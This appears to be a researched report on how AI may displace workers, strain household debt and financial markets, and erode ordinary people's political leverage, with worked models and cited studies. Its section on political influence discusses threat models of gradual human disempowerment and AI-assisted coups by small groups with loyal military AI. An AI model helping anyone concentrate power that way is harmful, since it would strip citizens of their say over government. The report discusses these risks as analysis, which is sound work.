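The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tallies the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. It began to list AI separately in May 2023. According to Kandasamy's account of its reports, employers attributed 4,247 cuts to AI in the rest of that year, 12,742 in 2024 and 54,836 in 2025. Ellison puts the number for the first five months of 2026 at 87,714, or 22% of all announced cuts. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month.

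The steep rise may reflect what AI does, what companies like to say about it, or both. Blaming AI makes a chief executive sound more modern than admitting to having hired too many people in 2021. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that economists and business leaders doubt many of these explanations. Some firms seem to be cutting staff to free up money for AI investment, so AI is the reason for those layoffs even though it isn't doing the work of the people who lost their jobs.

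The layoff count can also be too low. Companies that fear bad publicity may describe layoffs caused by automation as "restructuring", and a firm that leaves posts empty has no layoffs to announce. According to SIEPR, personnel managers see AI's influence mostly in merged roles and avoided hiring, which a layoff count would miss.

### Freelancers and creative workers

A company can stop using a freelancer without dismissing anybody, so freelancers can lose work quickly and with little trace in official statistics. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) studied companies' payments to online freelance marketplaces before and after ChatGPT's release. Companies that had relied heavily on these marketplaces later spent less on them and more on AI. According to a summary by Kharazian and colleagues, they spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work. Three cents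 of AI did not necessarily do a dollar's worth of work, because some of the companies may have wanted less work done or moved it to their own staff.

Other research that Stevens cites found that demand for writing and translation fell by 20 to 50%, while demand for skills such as building chatbots held steady or rose. Job postings for image creation also fell sharply. Writing, translation and image creation are among the clearest cases of AI replacing paid work, because the customer receives a finished text or picture and can compare it with what AI produces.

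Goldman's economists also see AI hurting employment in marketing and graphic design. Imas found that buyers pay extra for human-made art, but this offers these workers limited protection, because a company that needs an illustration for a brochure often won't care who made it, even if someone buying a print for the living room might.

### Exposure and the ability to cope

A worker whose job is exposed to AI is not necessarily vulnerable. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) compared exposure scores with American unemployment records from 2010 to 2020 and found that each score on its own predicted unemployment risk poorly. Those records predate ChatGPT, but exposed workers may still keep their jobs because demand grows, the law requires a person, or the exposed tasks are a minor part of the job. If a worker does lose her job, the harm depends heavily on what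 she can fall back on.

Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, call this adaptive capacity. Their index combines savings, age, how well a worker's skills transfer to other occupations and how dense the local job market is. Suppose the claims handler is 57, has two months' savings and lives in a town with one large office employer. A software developer of 35 in Seattle may do work that is more exposed, but she has savings, several possible employers within reach and skills that other industries want. The handler would probably suffer more from the same layoff. (Losses of earnings after a layoff can last for many years, which a later section takes up.)

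Manning and Aguirre find that workers who are more exposed to AI also tend to have more adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, in fields such as law, finance and software. About 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce they study, are highly exposed and have low adaptive capacity. Most of them do clerical work, as office clerks, secretaries or receptionists, and about 86% are women.

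Women are generally more exposed to AI than men. In Anthropic's data, workers in the most exposed quarter are 16 percentage points more likely to be female than workers with no exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find steeper average declines for young women than for young men, which they link to the jobs women hold. Within the most exposed fifth of occupations, men are more concentrated in technical work such as software development.

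There is little evidence that clerical workers are already losing their jobs in large numbers. Anthropic estimates that AI use already covers 67% of the work of data entry keyers, yet unemployment in exposed occupations has not clearly risen. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than other workers to move into office support jobs by the end of 2024, perhaps because a chatbot made up for experience they lacked. The main reason to worry about clerks is what would happen to them if employers started laying them off.

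Manning and Aguirre's index describes the average worker in an occupation, so it fits recent graduates poorly. Their youth counts in their favour, and many can move to another city. But a 23-year-old developer with student debt has none of the savings that make developers look secure, and she may not get the experience either if nobody gives her a first job.

### How many people could lose their jobs?

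Forecasts of AI job losses differ widely. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, as Humlum and Vestergaard recount. Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace over 9% of American workers during a ten-year transition, according to Windfall Trust. Executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) and its partners expect AI to reduce their firms' headcount by 1.2% over three years.

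The share of workers AI displaces differs from the share it leaves unemployed at any one time. If AI displaces 9% of workers over ten years, or 0.9% a year, and each needs six months to find another job, about 0.45% of the workforce is out of work because of AI at any given point. If finding work takes two years, the figure is 1.8%. If the displacement happens over two years instead of ten and finding work still takes two years, it approaches 9%. Speed and the supply of new jobs therefore matter as much as the number of jobs lost. The Carnegie Endowment similarly sorts the debate by when AI will do many tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new work.

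Anthropic's researchers calculate that laying off the most exposed tenth of American workers would raise unemployment from 4% to 13%, which is within Amodei's range. Nothing close to this has happened, but his five-year forecast runs until 2030. Forecasts of this kind have failed before. A well-known study classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, and a decade later employment in most of them had grown healthily. Unlike offshoring, AI keeps gaining abilities, so more jobs may become vulnerable while economists are still testing earlier predictions.

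### If AI could also run capable robots

Almost all of this evidence concerns work at a computer. By Anthropic's measure, 30% of American workers have no exposure, including cooks, mechanics, bartenders and dishwashers. The most exposed quarter earn 47% more on average than these unexposed workers and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Capable robots would extend the risk to people with lower pay and probably smaller savings. A larger share of the workers at risk would then be men, since women are overrepresented in the jobs most exposed today.

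Factories and warehouses would probably change before homes and building sites, because their owners can rearrange them to suit machines, while a plumber, for example, works in a different bathroom every day. Amelia Michael, whose work Windfall Trust summarises, argues that industrial robots will be more useful than humanoid ones if factories reorganise around them. Robots would spread more slowly than software, so manual workers may get more warning than translators did. For now, AI is adding to some manual work, and Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend.

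Robots would also take over some of the jobs that displaced office workers could otherwise move into. Cashiers, cleaners and freight handlers are the largest groups in the least exposed third of occupations, according to Atkinson and Yamco.

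## Could lost wages set off a wider economic crisis?

Lost wages could set off a wider economic crisis if AI replaced workers much faster than they found other jobs and nobody else spent the money they used to earn. No such crisis had begun by December 2026. During the year, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank of England warned of nearly the opposite danger, that AI might earn too little to justify the money invested in it.

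### One firm's staff are another firm's customers

When the insurer in the earlier example replaces its claims handlers, it saves their salaries. The shops and restaurants where the handlers spent money lose some sales, and the insurer may lose a few policies. The insurer can ignore nearly all of this damage because it falls on other companies. But if those companies replace their staff too, the insurer loses customers.

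Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model this with N identical firms that sell the same product. Replacing a worker saves a firm s, the wage w minus the cost of the AI. Laid-off workers recover a share η of their pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income on the firms' product. Each replaced job therefore costs the firms, taken together, lost sales of

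ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The loss spreads evenly, so the firm that replaces the worker bears only ℓ/N of it. Leaving aside the cost of reorganising the work, a single firm gains by replacing workers if s is greater than ℓ/N, while the firms as a group gain only if s is greater than ℓ. They are trapped when

ℓ/N < s < ℓ

The problem can arise with only two firms. Suppose each employs 100 people at $5,000 a month, and AI can do each job for $2,000, saving $3,000. Each worker spends $4,000 a month on the firms' products, split evenly between the two firms, and has no other income after a layoff. Replacing one worker therefore costs each firm $2,000 a month in sales. The firm that replaced the worker still gains $1,000 a month, while its rival loses $2,000.

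| Change in monthly profit | B keeps its staff | B replaces its staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps its staff | None for either firm | A loses $200,000, B gains $100,000 |
| A replaces its staff | A gains $100,000, B loses $200,000 | Both lose $100,000 |

Each firm is $100,000 better off replacing its staff, whatever the other does, so both do it and both end up poorer. Seeing this coming does not help them, and neither does a promise to hold back, because each would gain by breaking it. Competition makes the problem worse, because one of ten firms would bear only $400 of the $4,000 loss, while a monopolist would bear all of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect automation to be most excessive in industries with many competitors, such as customer support.

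In practice some jobs are harder to automate than others, so firms automate only some of them. In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and they recover 30% of any lost pay. Firms in a highly competitive market then automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their joint profit. With these numbers, this excess automation leaves owners with exactly what they would have earned without AI.

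The trap depends on how much AI costs. If the AI in the two-firm example cost $500 instead of $2,000, each replaced job would save $4,500 and cost the firms $4,000 in sales. Each firm would gain $50,000 a month if both replaced everyone, so the owners would no longer share an interest in restraint. With very cheap AI, the main problem would be distribution, with workers losing and owners gaining, though some over-automation would remain wherever reorganising the work was costly.

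The model also doesn't include a recession. Firms produce as much as before, and the price falls until customers buy everything. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider their single industry a cautious choice because real layoffs also hurt sales in other industries. That is true, but modeling a single industry also leaves out money that comes back from elsewhere, such as whatever the AI supplier does with its $2,000. They present the result as a vulnerability, not a description of the present economy. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be the sign to look for.

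### Debts that depend on salaries

Debt could turn a loss of sales into a financial crisis. A bank that grants a 30-year mortgage expects the borrower to keep earning about as much as she does now. At 6.5% interest, the claims handler's $1,500 a month would cover the payments on a loan of about $237,000. If she alone loses her job, she can sell the house and repay the bank, but if the town's biggest office employer lays off several hundred people, many of them may have to sell at once, for less than they owe. The bank then takes losses and may lend less to people who still have jobs, which pushes house prices and spending down further.

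American households owed $19.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to New York Fed figures that McBride (2026) quotes in *Q3 NY Fed Report*. About 70% of this was mortgage debt. Kommersant's *Задолженность американцев по кредитным картам достигла рекордных $1,29 трлн* (2026) lists $13.4 trillion in mortgages, $1.73 trillion in car loans and $1.29 trillion in credit card debt.

Borrowers are under some strain, but far less than in the last financial crisis. *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026) reports that 5% of household debt was in some form of trouble, about the same as before the pandemic. Mortgage Bankers Association figures in McBride's *MBA* (2026) show that 4.42% of mortgages had late payments, up from 3.99% a year earlier. The association says this rate follows unemployment closely, and links the recent strain to shrinking savings,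 rising non-housing debt and wages that lag behind inflation. It does not mention AI.

Lenders have also been careful. Most recent mortgages went to people with credit scores above 760, and almost none to people below 620, unlike in the years before the 2008 crash. This protects well against an ordinary recession but may protect less well against job losses from AI, because a credit score mainly reflects how somebody handled past debts, and a lawyer may have a perfect record because her salary never stopped. As the previous section described, the workers most exposed to AI earn more than average, so borrowers whom banks consider safe could lose their income. Many of them also have savings, which would delay missed payments and might prevent them if the borrowers found new work soon enough.

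High earners also matter because of how much they spend, though nobody knows the exact amount. A Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) compares two estimates of the share of American consumer spending by the top tenth of households by income. Moody's Analytics puts it at 45.8% and the Bureau of Labor Statistics at 22.9%. The bureau's survey probably misses a lot of spending by the rich, who are reluctant to answer it. The Moody's figure looks too high, because these households receive only about 30 to 37% of all income after taxes and transfers and save a larger share of it than other households do.

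If one in ten of these households cut its spending by 40%, total consumer spending would fall by 0.9% based on the official figure, or 1.8% based on Moody's. Either drop would noticeably hurt the economy, but wouldn't be a collapse by itself.

People may also cut their spending before they lose any wages. Confidence among high earners fell by 17.8 points in February 2026, the steepest drop in eight years outside the pandemic, according to *February 2026 Macro Update* (Leer and Bruun, 2026). Share prices were near a record high, so Leer and Bruun attribute the drop to worries about jobs. However, confidence is a weak guide to spending, and unemployment was still only 4.0% in November.

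### A fictional crisis in 2028

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story written with Alap Shah in which lost wages lead to a wider economic crisis. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, and its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, AI agents have taken over a large part of office work, and consumer spending has collapsed as a result. Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. According to Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026), the trouble extends to the $13 trillion mortgage market and to private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds instead of banks.

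Share prices dipped that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The trading firm Citadel Securities responded with a report by Frank Flight arguing against the scenario with current economic data, according to Fortune (2026).

Such data can show that the spiral had not started, and nine months later it still had not. They are weaker evidence about 2028, because the AI in the story is much more capable than what companies were using in early 2026. But the story's timetable looks hard to meet. Unemployment would have to rise by more than six percentage points in 19 months to reach 10.2% by June 2028, putting roughly ten million more Americans out of work. In the last financial crisis, it took 22 months to rise by five points.

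### Who would replace the lost spending?

The wages an employer saves become income for others. In the two-firm example, the firm's owners receive $3,000 of a $5,000 salary and the AI supplier receives $2,000. If the owners and the supplier each spent 80% of that money, as the worker did, total spending would stay the same, though different businesses would receive it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that owners would spend enough, since people with high incomes tend to save more of each extra dollar. In their model the problem disappears only if owners spend at least ℓ/s of their profits on the industry's product, which in the example is an impossible 133%. But they leave out the AI supplier's income and treat saving as a loss of demand. Savings that pay for a new data centre or power station are also spent, partly on wages. This offset works while there are enough profitable things to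 build, but fails if owners mostly want to hold cash and safe bonds while companies see no reason to expand because their customers have become poorer.

Falling prices would also help, especially people without debts, if competition forced companies to pass on their savings. The claims handler has $3,600 a month after tax, insurance and pension contributions, and $1,500 of it goes to the mortgage. If her take-home pay and all shop prices fell by a quarter, she would have $1,200 left after the mortgage instead of $2,100, and it would buy 24% less. A tenant with the same pay cut whose rent also fell by a quarter would be no worse off. Lower prices would not help someone with no income.

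Central banks can respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, which makes it cheaper to borrow and invest. This works well when the shortage of spending is temporary and inflation is low. Lower rates do little for a laid-off worker, because banks are unlikely to lend to her without a salary. Mass displacement would probably lower inflation and so allow rate cuts, but another shock could raise inflation and prevent them. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reported that conflict in the Middle East had driven up energy prices, which were adding to inflation and contributing to higher interest rates.

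Governments can send money directly to the people who lost income. In the example, replacing a quarter of each laid-off worker's pay would reduce the lost sales to $3,000 per job, the same as the saving. The two firms together would then break even on automating, and any more support would make it profitable for them. Unemployment insurance automatically provides some of this support for a limited time. Further support would require governments to borrow just as their revenue from taxes on wages was shrinking. Government bond yields are already near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, according to the Bank of England. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) of the IMF warn in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that policymakers have "much less room" to support the economy after a shock than they used to. A government could probably borrow enough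 if lenders trusted it to tax the extra output from AI later.

Because all of this takes time, the speed of displacement matters a lot. A borrower with the handler's mortgage still owes 98% of the loan after two years and 56% after twenty. If office pay declined over twenty years, banks could make smaller loans to new borrowers while existing borrowers paid down their debts. A collapse within two years would hit almost the whole stock of loans, probably before a legislature had agreed on new benefits or companies had built enough to employ people elsewhere.

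A country could also avoid the crisis without replacing the lost wages. If owners bought and built enough to keep total spending up, banks and most businesses would be fine, but the handler would still have no income.

### A crash because AI earns too little

Vamvakidis and Wu name three rising risks to financial markets: a fall in AI-related asset prices, a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. They don't list mass job loss. Their worry about AI is that investment and profits will disappoint.

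Circular financing makes this worse. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that promises to buy $10 billion of its chips. The developer then has cash, the chipmaker has orders, and both look healthier to lenders. If the developer's customers pay less than it hoped, the chipmaker loses future sales and part of its investment at the same time. The IMF examined 14 such deals made since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt, in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

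The Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It expects hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It also puts these companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this figure includes leases, guarantees and promised purchases as well as debt, and is not an estimate of losses.

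The Bank of England found that swings in expected AI earnings had made markets more volatile, but that little stress had spread between markets and the British financial system had held up. EconoTimes adds that lower-rated borrowers linked to AI already pay more to borrow. Andrew Bailey, the bank's governor, warned in November that trouble could come even if AI profits were merely late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

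At the end of 2026, there is more evidence for this danger than for the wage spiral, because the debts already exist but mass layoffs have not happened. A crash would reduce the value of households' pensions and shares and put some data-centre builders out of work. It would resemble an ordinary recession, in which people can return to similar jobs once spending recovers. In a crisis of lost wages, many jobs would not return, because AI would do them well.

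AI could replace many workers and still earn its investors very little if competition between AI companies pushed prices low enough. Lenders would then lose money on both mortgages and data centres. A crash would slow the development of better AI by reducing funding for research. But whoever bought the chips from bankrupt owners could sell computing cheaply, which would lower the most that an employer would pay a person for work that AI can do.

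## Would people whose work is not needed keep political influence?

Most remedies for lost wages depend on a government that is willing to keep paying for them. People who live on transfers could probably make a government keep paying as long as elections decide who governs and the police and army respect the result. Some researchers doubt that this influence would last, because governments have always needed their citizens' work and AGI could end that need. No country has been in that position, so the evidence comes from analogies, mostly with oil-rich states and the spread of the vote in Europe.

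### Why governments invest in people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have needed labour, taxes and military service from their citizens. A government that taxes a claims handler's salary benefits if she can read, stays healthy and gets to work. One that needs a large army has to keep its soldiers' families reasonably content. Drawing on Charles Tilly's work, the paper attributes much of the growth of public schooling and political rights to this dependence. Even dictators need people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders.

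The best-known warning that AGI could end this dependence began with Rudolf Laine's essay on capital after AGI, which Scott Alexander answered. Luke Drago named the idea in *The Intelligence Curse* and compared AGI with coal and oil. Drago and Laine then expanded their essays into a series, also called *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They give three reasons why states have treated people better over the past few centuries: moral ideas changed, societies became rich enough to help the poor, and free, educated citizens made a state stronger than its rivals. AGI would add to the wealth and have an unclear effect on morals, but it would remove the third reason.

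If most people's work were no longer needed, a government could collect most of its revenue from AI companies and the firms that use their products. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the state would have less reason to fund schools, because the pupils would never earn taxable wages. If AI could also do the work of police and soldiers, rulers would need very few people's cooperation to stay in power. Everyone else's rights and income would depend on goodwill, or on institutions that people had built while employers and governments still needed their work.

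Competition between states could weaken that goodwill. Drago and Laine illustrate this with ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. When plentiful iron made it possible to arm whole infantries, armies grew, power spread and inequality fell. They fear AI will work more like bronze, and that a country with a generous basic income would fall behind one that spent the money on AI. This seems less of a problem in a very rich economy. If supporting people costs 20% of national income today and income grows tenfold, the same support would cost 2%, a small handicap. The handicap would be larger if AI companies bid up the price of the land and energy that people need to live.

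### Who would lose control

In Drago and Laine's account, most people lose power to those who own capital when AGI arrives. These owners can buy superhuman labour in any field, so nobody without capital can rise through talent or hard work. Their best case resembles a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but few can change anything. In a worse case, the owners become a permanent aristocracy.

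Kulveit and colleagues think that the owners and officials could lose control too. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and judgement. AI would weaken both. A company director who checked every decision would lose business to one who let AI decide. Politicians would come to rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. People would have less and less say over the results, even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

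The two accounts overlap, since Drago and Laine expect people to stay in charge of powerful organisations "at least for a while", but not necessarily permanently. They have different implications for compensation, however. If the danger is a selfish elite, taxing it and sharing the money would solve much of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution also gives the state new leverage over people, because those who used to fund the government would depend on it for their income. Drago and Laine accept that institutions alone may not be enough, and also want developers to build AI that keeps ordinary people economically useful. That would help as long as a person working with AI does better than AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as human oversight of critical decisions, but concede that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

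### States that live on oil

The main evidence in Drago and Laine's series *The Intelligence Curse* is the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. Economists call a country that lives mainly on income from such resources a rentier state. In the nineteenth century, Peru earned so much from exporting guano, a fertiliser, that it could drop a tax on its own people and put off modernising its government. Drago and Laine cite this case in a reply to critics on the forum LessWrong.

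Two modern oil states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, make a better test because they had so much in common. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had one autocrat for decades afterwards. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109 and most people there stayed in deep poverty.

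Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Oman's leaders faced subversion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win the population over. A state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them, but Oman's did so because they could endanger it. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people after AGI, because AI surveillance could detect a revolt early, drones could defeat it, and rulers could withdraw any concessions once the danger passed.

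Norway is the usual counterexample. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts and little corruption. Its state-owned investment fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly strong democracies did not.

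This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil. Norwegians still do the work in their economy and could bring it to a halt, so the country's institutions have never been tested without that leverage. Saudi Arabia, which gets 75% of its government revenue from oil, is closer to the AGI case and is not a democracy.

Drago and Laine also compare Norway with Congo, but a critic on LessWrong objects that the two countries differ in too many ways to prove anything about institutions. The objection is fair, and political scientists still disagree about how to measure the resource curse and how much of it oil causes. Comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea avoids some of this problem, but two countries are still limited evidence.

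Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which was 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022. They would take a rise towards the levels in oil states as a sign that the curse had begun. But the share would also rise if a government were successfully taxing AI profits to support people who had lost their wages. A better test would be whether spending on those people kept up.

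### The vote and the threat of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that Europe's elites, who once had nearly all the political power, extended the vote to prevent revolution. Suppose crowds fill the capital after a bad harvest, and the rich offer every poor family some money. The families know the payments may stop next year, when the crowds have gone home, so they may prefer to revolt while they can. The vote is a more believable offer because it lets them help set taxes in later years too.

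Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested this theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government would have felt, and their results supported the theory. For instance, democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany (Democratic Audit, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*). Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to wider voting rights, which fits the idea that states made concessions to people they needed as soldiers. An earlier version of the paper found little support for the rival theory that the vote spread because societies modernised.

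If this is right, dictators who had AGI and robot armies would have little reason to give their people the vote. The implications for people who can already vote are less clear, because the theory explains how people gained the vote better than whether they would keep it once the threat had gone. Abolishing elections takes the cooperation of many officials, judges and soldiers, all of whom are human for now.

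### Voters who live on transfers

Trammell and Ho say the pessimistic view may be "too fatalistic", because many pensioners and disabled people already live on transfers. They describe taxation as a stable arrangement among taxpayers. If one rich citizen cheats, the others' taxes fund the courts that make him pay, and the others keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. But Trammell and Ho admit that, by the same logic, robot owners could keep up voluntary gifts to everyone else without any government. A shock or a new deal among the owners could end these gifts, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such gifts.

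Pensioners are in a much stronger position than people who rely on gifts, because they vote in large numbers. In the 2024 European Parliament elections, 65% of eligible voters over 55 voted, compared with 36% of those under 25, according to Green European Journal's *Grey Power*. Vlandas observes in *Grey power, pension reforms and the politics of slow growth in Europe* that as the share of older voters rises, protecting pensions becomes safer for politicians, even at the expense of investment in education or research.

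Suppose a country has 100 voters, of whom 60 work, 25 are pensioners and 15 live on other benefits. A party that wants to cut pensions has to overcome opposition from the pensioners and from the many workers who have elderly parents or expect to grow old themselves. After AGI, perhaps five voters live on what they own and 95 on transfers. The 95 would easily win a fair election. But if the government cancelled the election, nobody could stop the economy until it gave in, as the 60 workers could have done before AGI. Today's pensioners benefit from a democracy that other people's work helps to protect. They are therefore good evidence of how elections treat people who don't work, but weak evidence about whether elections would survive if hardly anyone worked.

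Some economists worry instead that voters who depend on transfers would have too much influence. *The End of the Golden Bargain* (Hartwich, 2026) recalls James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's argument that democracies tend towards deficits, partly because these voters become a larger share of the electorate at each election. On that view, a country where nearly everyone lived on transfers would spend too much on them. Both worries could be justified at different times. Voters could demand more than the economy can pay while elections still affect policy, then get little if elections stop affecting it.

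Voting also does not guarantee generous redistribution. The United States and Finland both hold elections, but Finland's government redistributes far more. Before taxes and transfers, the two countries have nearly the same inequality, with Gini coefficients of 0.505 and 0.512, according to OECD data that Ova cites in *Crisis without Collapse* (2026). After taxes and transfers, the coefficient is 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland.

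*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections might continue, but think they could matter less. AI companies could use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and laws might become too complicated for voters to follow.

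### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* in *Why do we need social singularity?* for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Every feedback in the *Gradual Disempowerment* model makes the problem worse. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, perhaps well before AGI exists, because they respond to what they think is coming. This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but resistance might fail, or might not lead to better support for people without work.

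Survey evidence suggests that people whose work is not needed might lose political influence. *What is Work For?* (2026), which covers more than 5,000 workers, links the belief that AI will take one's job to support for redistribution, but only in some groups, such as people who value work for its status or sense of community. It also finds that "transactional" workers are the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's political system. In Britain, these workers were more in favour of dismantling political institutions than people who find work rewarding in itself. Anger about lost jobs could therefore weaken the institutions that would have to deliver compensation.

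The speed of the losses may matter as well. In Ova's model, people revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and only until they get used to being poorer. The opportunity lasts roughly

k* ≈ (1/γ) ln(Δ/ε)

years, where Δ is the size of the fall, ε is the smallest fall that would still move people to revolt and γ is the speed at which they adapt. If people get used to half of a loss in two years, γ is about 0.35, and a fall seven times the minimum leaves between five and six years. Using estimates from research on happiness, Ova gets four to nine years. A decline slow enough for people to adapt along the way might never provoke a revolt at all. Ova's historical support is thin, since it consists of a few successful revolutions, such as those of 1789 and 1917. But the model does suggest how a gradual loss of income could meet less resistance than Jedlička expects.

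Another LessWrong critic of *The Intelligence Curse* thinks that economic incentives work too slowly to be the main danger, and that AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying are more likely to take power from the public. The authors reply that such coups and lobbying become easier once the economy no longer needs most people, and they admit that the series deals with propaganda only briefly. The critic is probably right that a coup could come first, since a small group with loyal military AI could seize power while most people still had jobs.

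### What to secure while workers still have leverage

If influence depends partly on being needed, people should secure their protection before AGI arrives. Trammell and Ho expect better technology to create more technical options for sharing control of machines, but they similarly warn that the politically feasible options may at some point start to shrink. The best time to act could come well before AI can do every job, because the last workers employers still need would be few. Those workers may be able to demand very high pay, but they might not use their position to help everyone else.

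Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also suggests that people need lasting power over compensation as well as the money, since a promise of $2,000 a month is worth little if next year's government can cancel it. Fair elections and independent courts are therefore part of any compensation plan. So are limits on automating the police and army, because a human officer can refuse an order to ignore an election result. Some forms of support also give citizens more control than others. Unions can negotiate over automation while strikes still cost employers money.

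Protections that governments grant under political pressure can last. Ova mentions Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor who introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when his government feared the socialists. The insurance outlived Bismarck and the German Empire. But Germany needed its workers throughout that time, so this example doesn't show whether such a programme would survive AGI.

Acting early is risky because the forecasts may be wrong. A permanent income for everyone would be an expensive precaution if most people kept their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies will try to get around any rule that makes them give up large profits, and that countries which restrain AI alone may lose ground to others. Fair elections, honest courts and human control of the army are worth having even if AGI never comes, so strengthening them now is much easier to justify. For expensive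 measures such as a permanent income, a legislature could pass a law now that starts payments only if labour's share of income falls below a set level. A later government could still repeal the law before payments began, unless the constitution made that difficult.

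## How much do laid-off workers lose, and what do existing programmes replace?

Experienced workers who lose their jobs in a mass layoff usually earn less for many years, even after they find new work. In the United States, the loss typically totals one to three years' pay, and unemployment benefits replace only a small part of it. In American studies, wage insurance and training tied to particular employers have done better than most other help, but both depend on employers wanting to hire.

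### Years of lower pay

The best-known estimate comes from Pennsylvania. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed people who had spent at least six years with an employer and left while it was cutting a large part of its staff. It compared their pay with what they had earned before and with the pay of similar people who kept their jobs. The laid-off workers' pay began to fall before they left, dropped sharply afterwards and only partly recovered. Six years after leaving, they still earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have. The losses varied little by age or sex and were large even for people who moved to a similar firm.

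The claims handler in the earlier example earned $60,000 a year, so a 25% loss would cut her annual earnings by $15,000 long after she had found a new job. Much of her knowledge of her old company's systems and customers would be of little use to another employer, and she would lose any extra pay that came with seniority.

Workers lose much more when they are laid off in a recession. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records to add up men's losses over the 20 years after a mass layoff, discounting later losses by 5% a year so that a dollar lost after ten years counts as 61 cents. On average, men lost 1.4 years of their former pay if they were laid off when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. AI could push many people into the job market at once, so the higher figure may be the better guide to a fast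 transition. It could still be too low, because it comes from a period in which most laid-off workers eventually found other jobs.

These studies cover people with steady jobs, while the clearest losses from AI so far fall on young people who haven't been hired. The nearest comparison is with students who graduate in a recession. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that male Canadian graduates who entered the job market in a recession initially earned about 9% less than those who graduated in better times, and took around ten years to catch up. They did so partly by moving to better employers as the economy recovered, which would be harder if AI kept taking over entry-level work.

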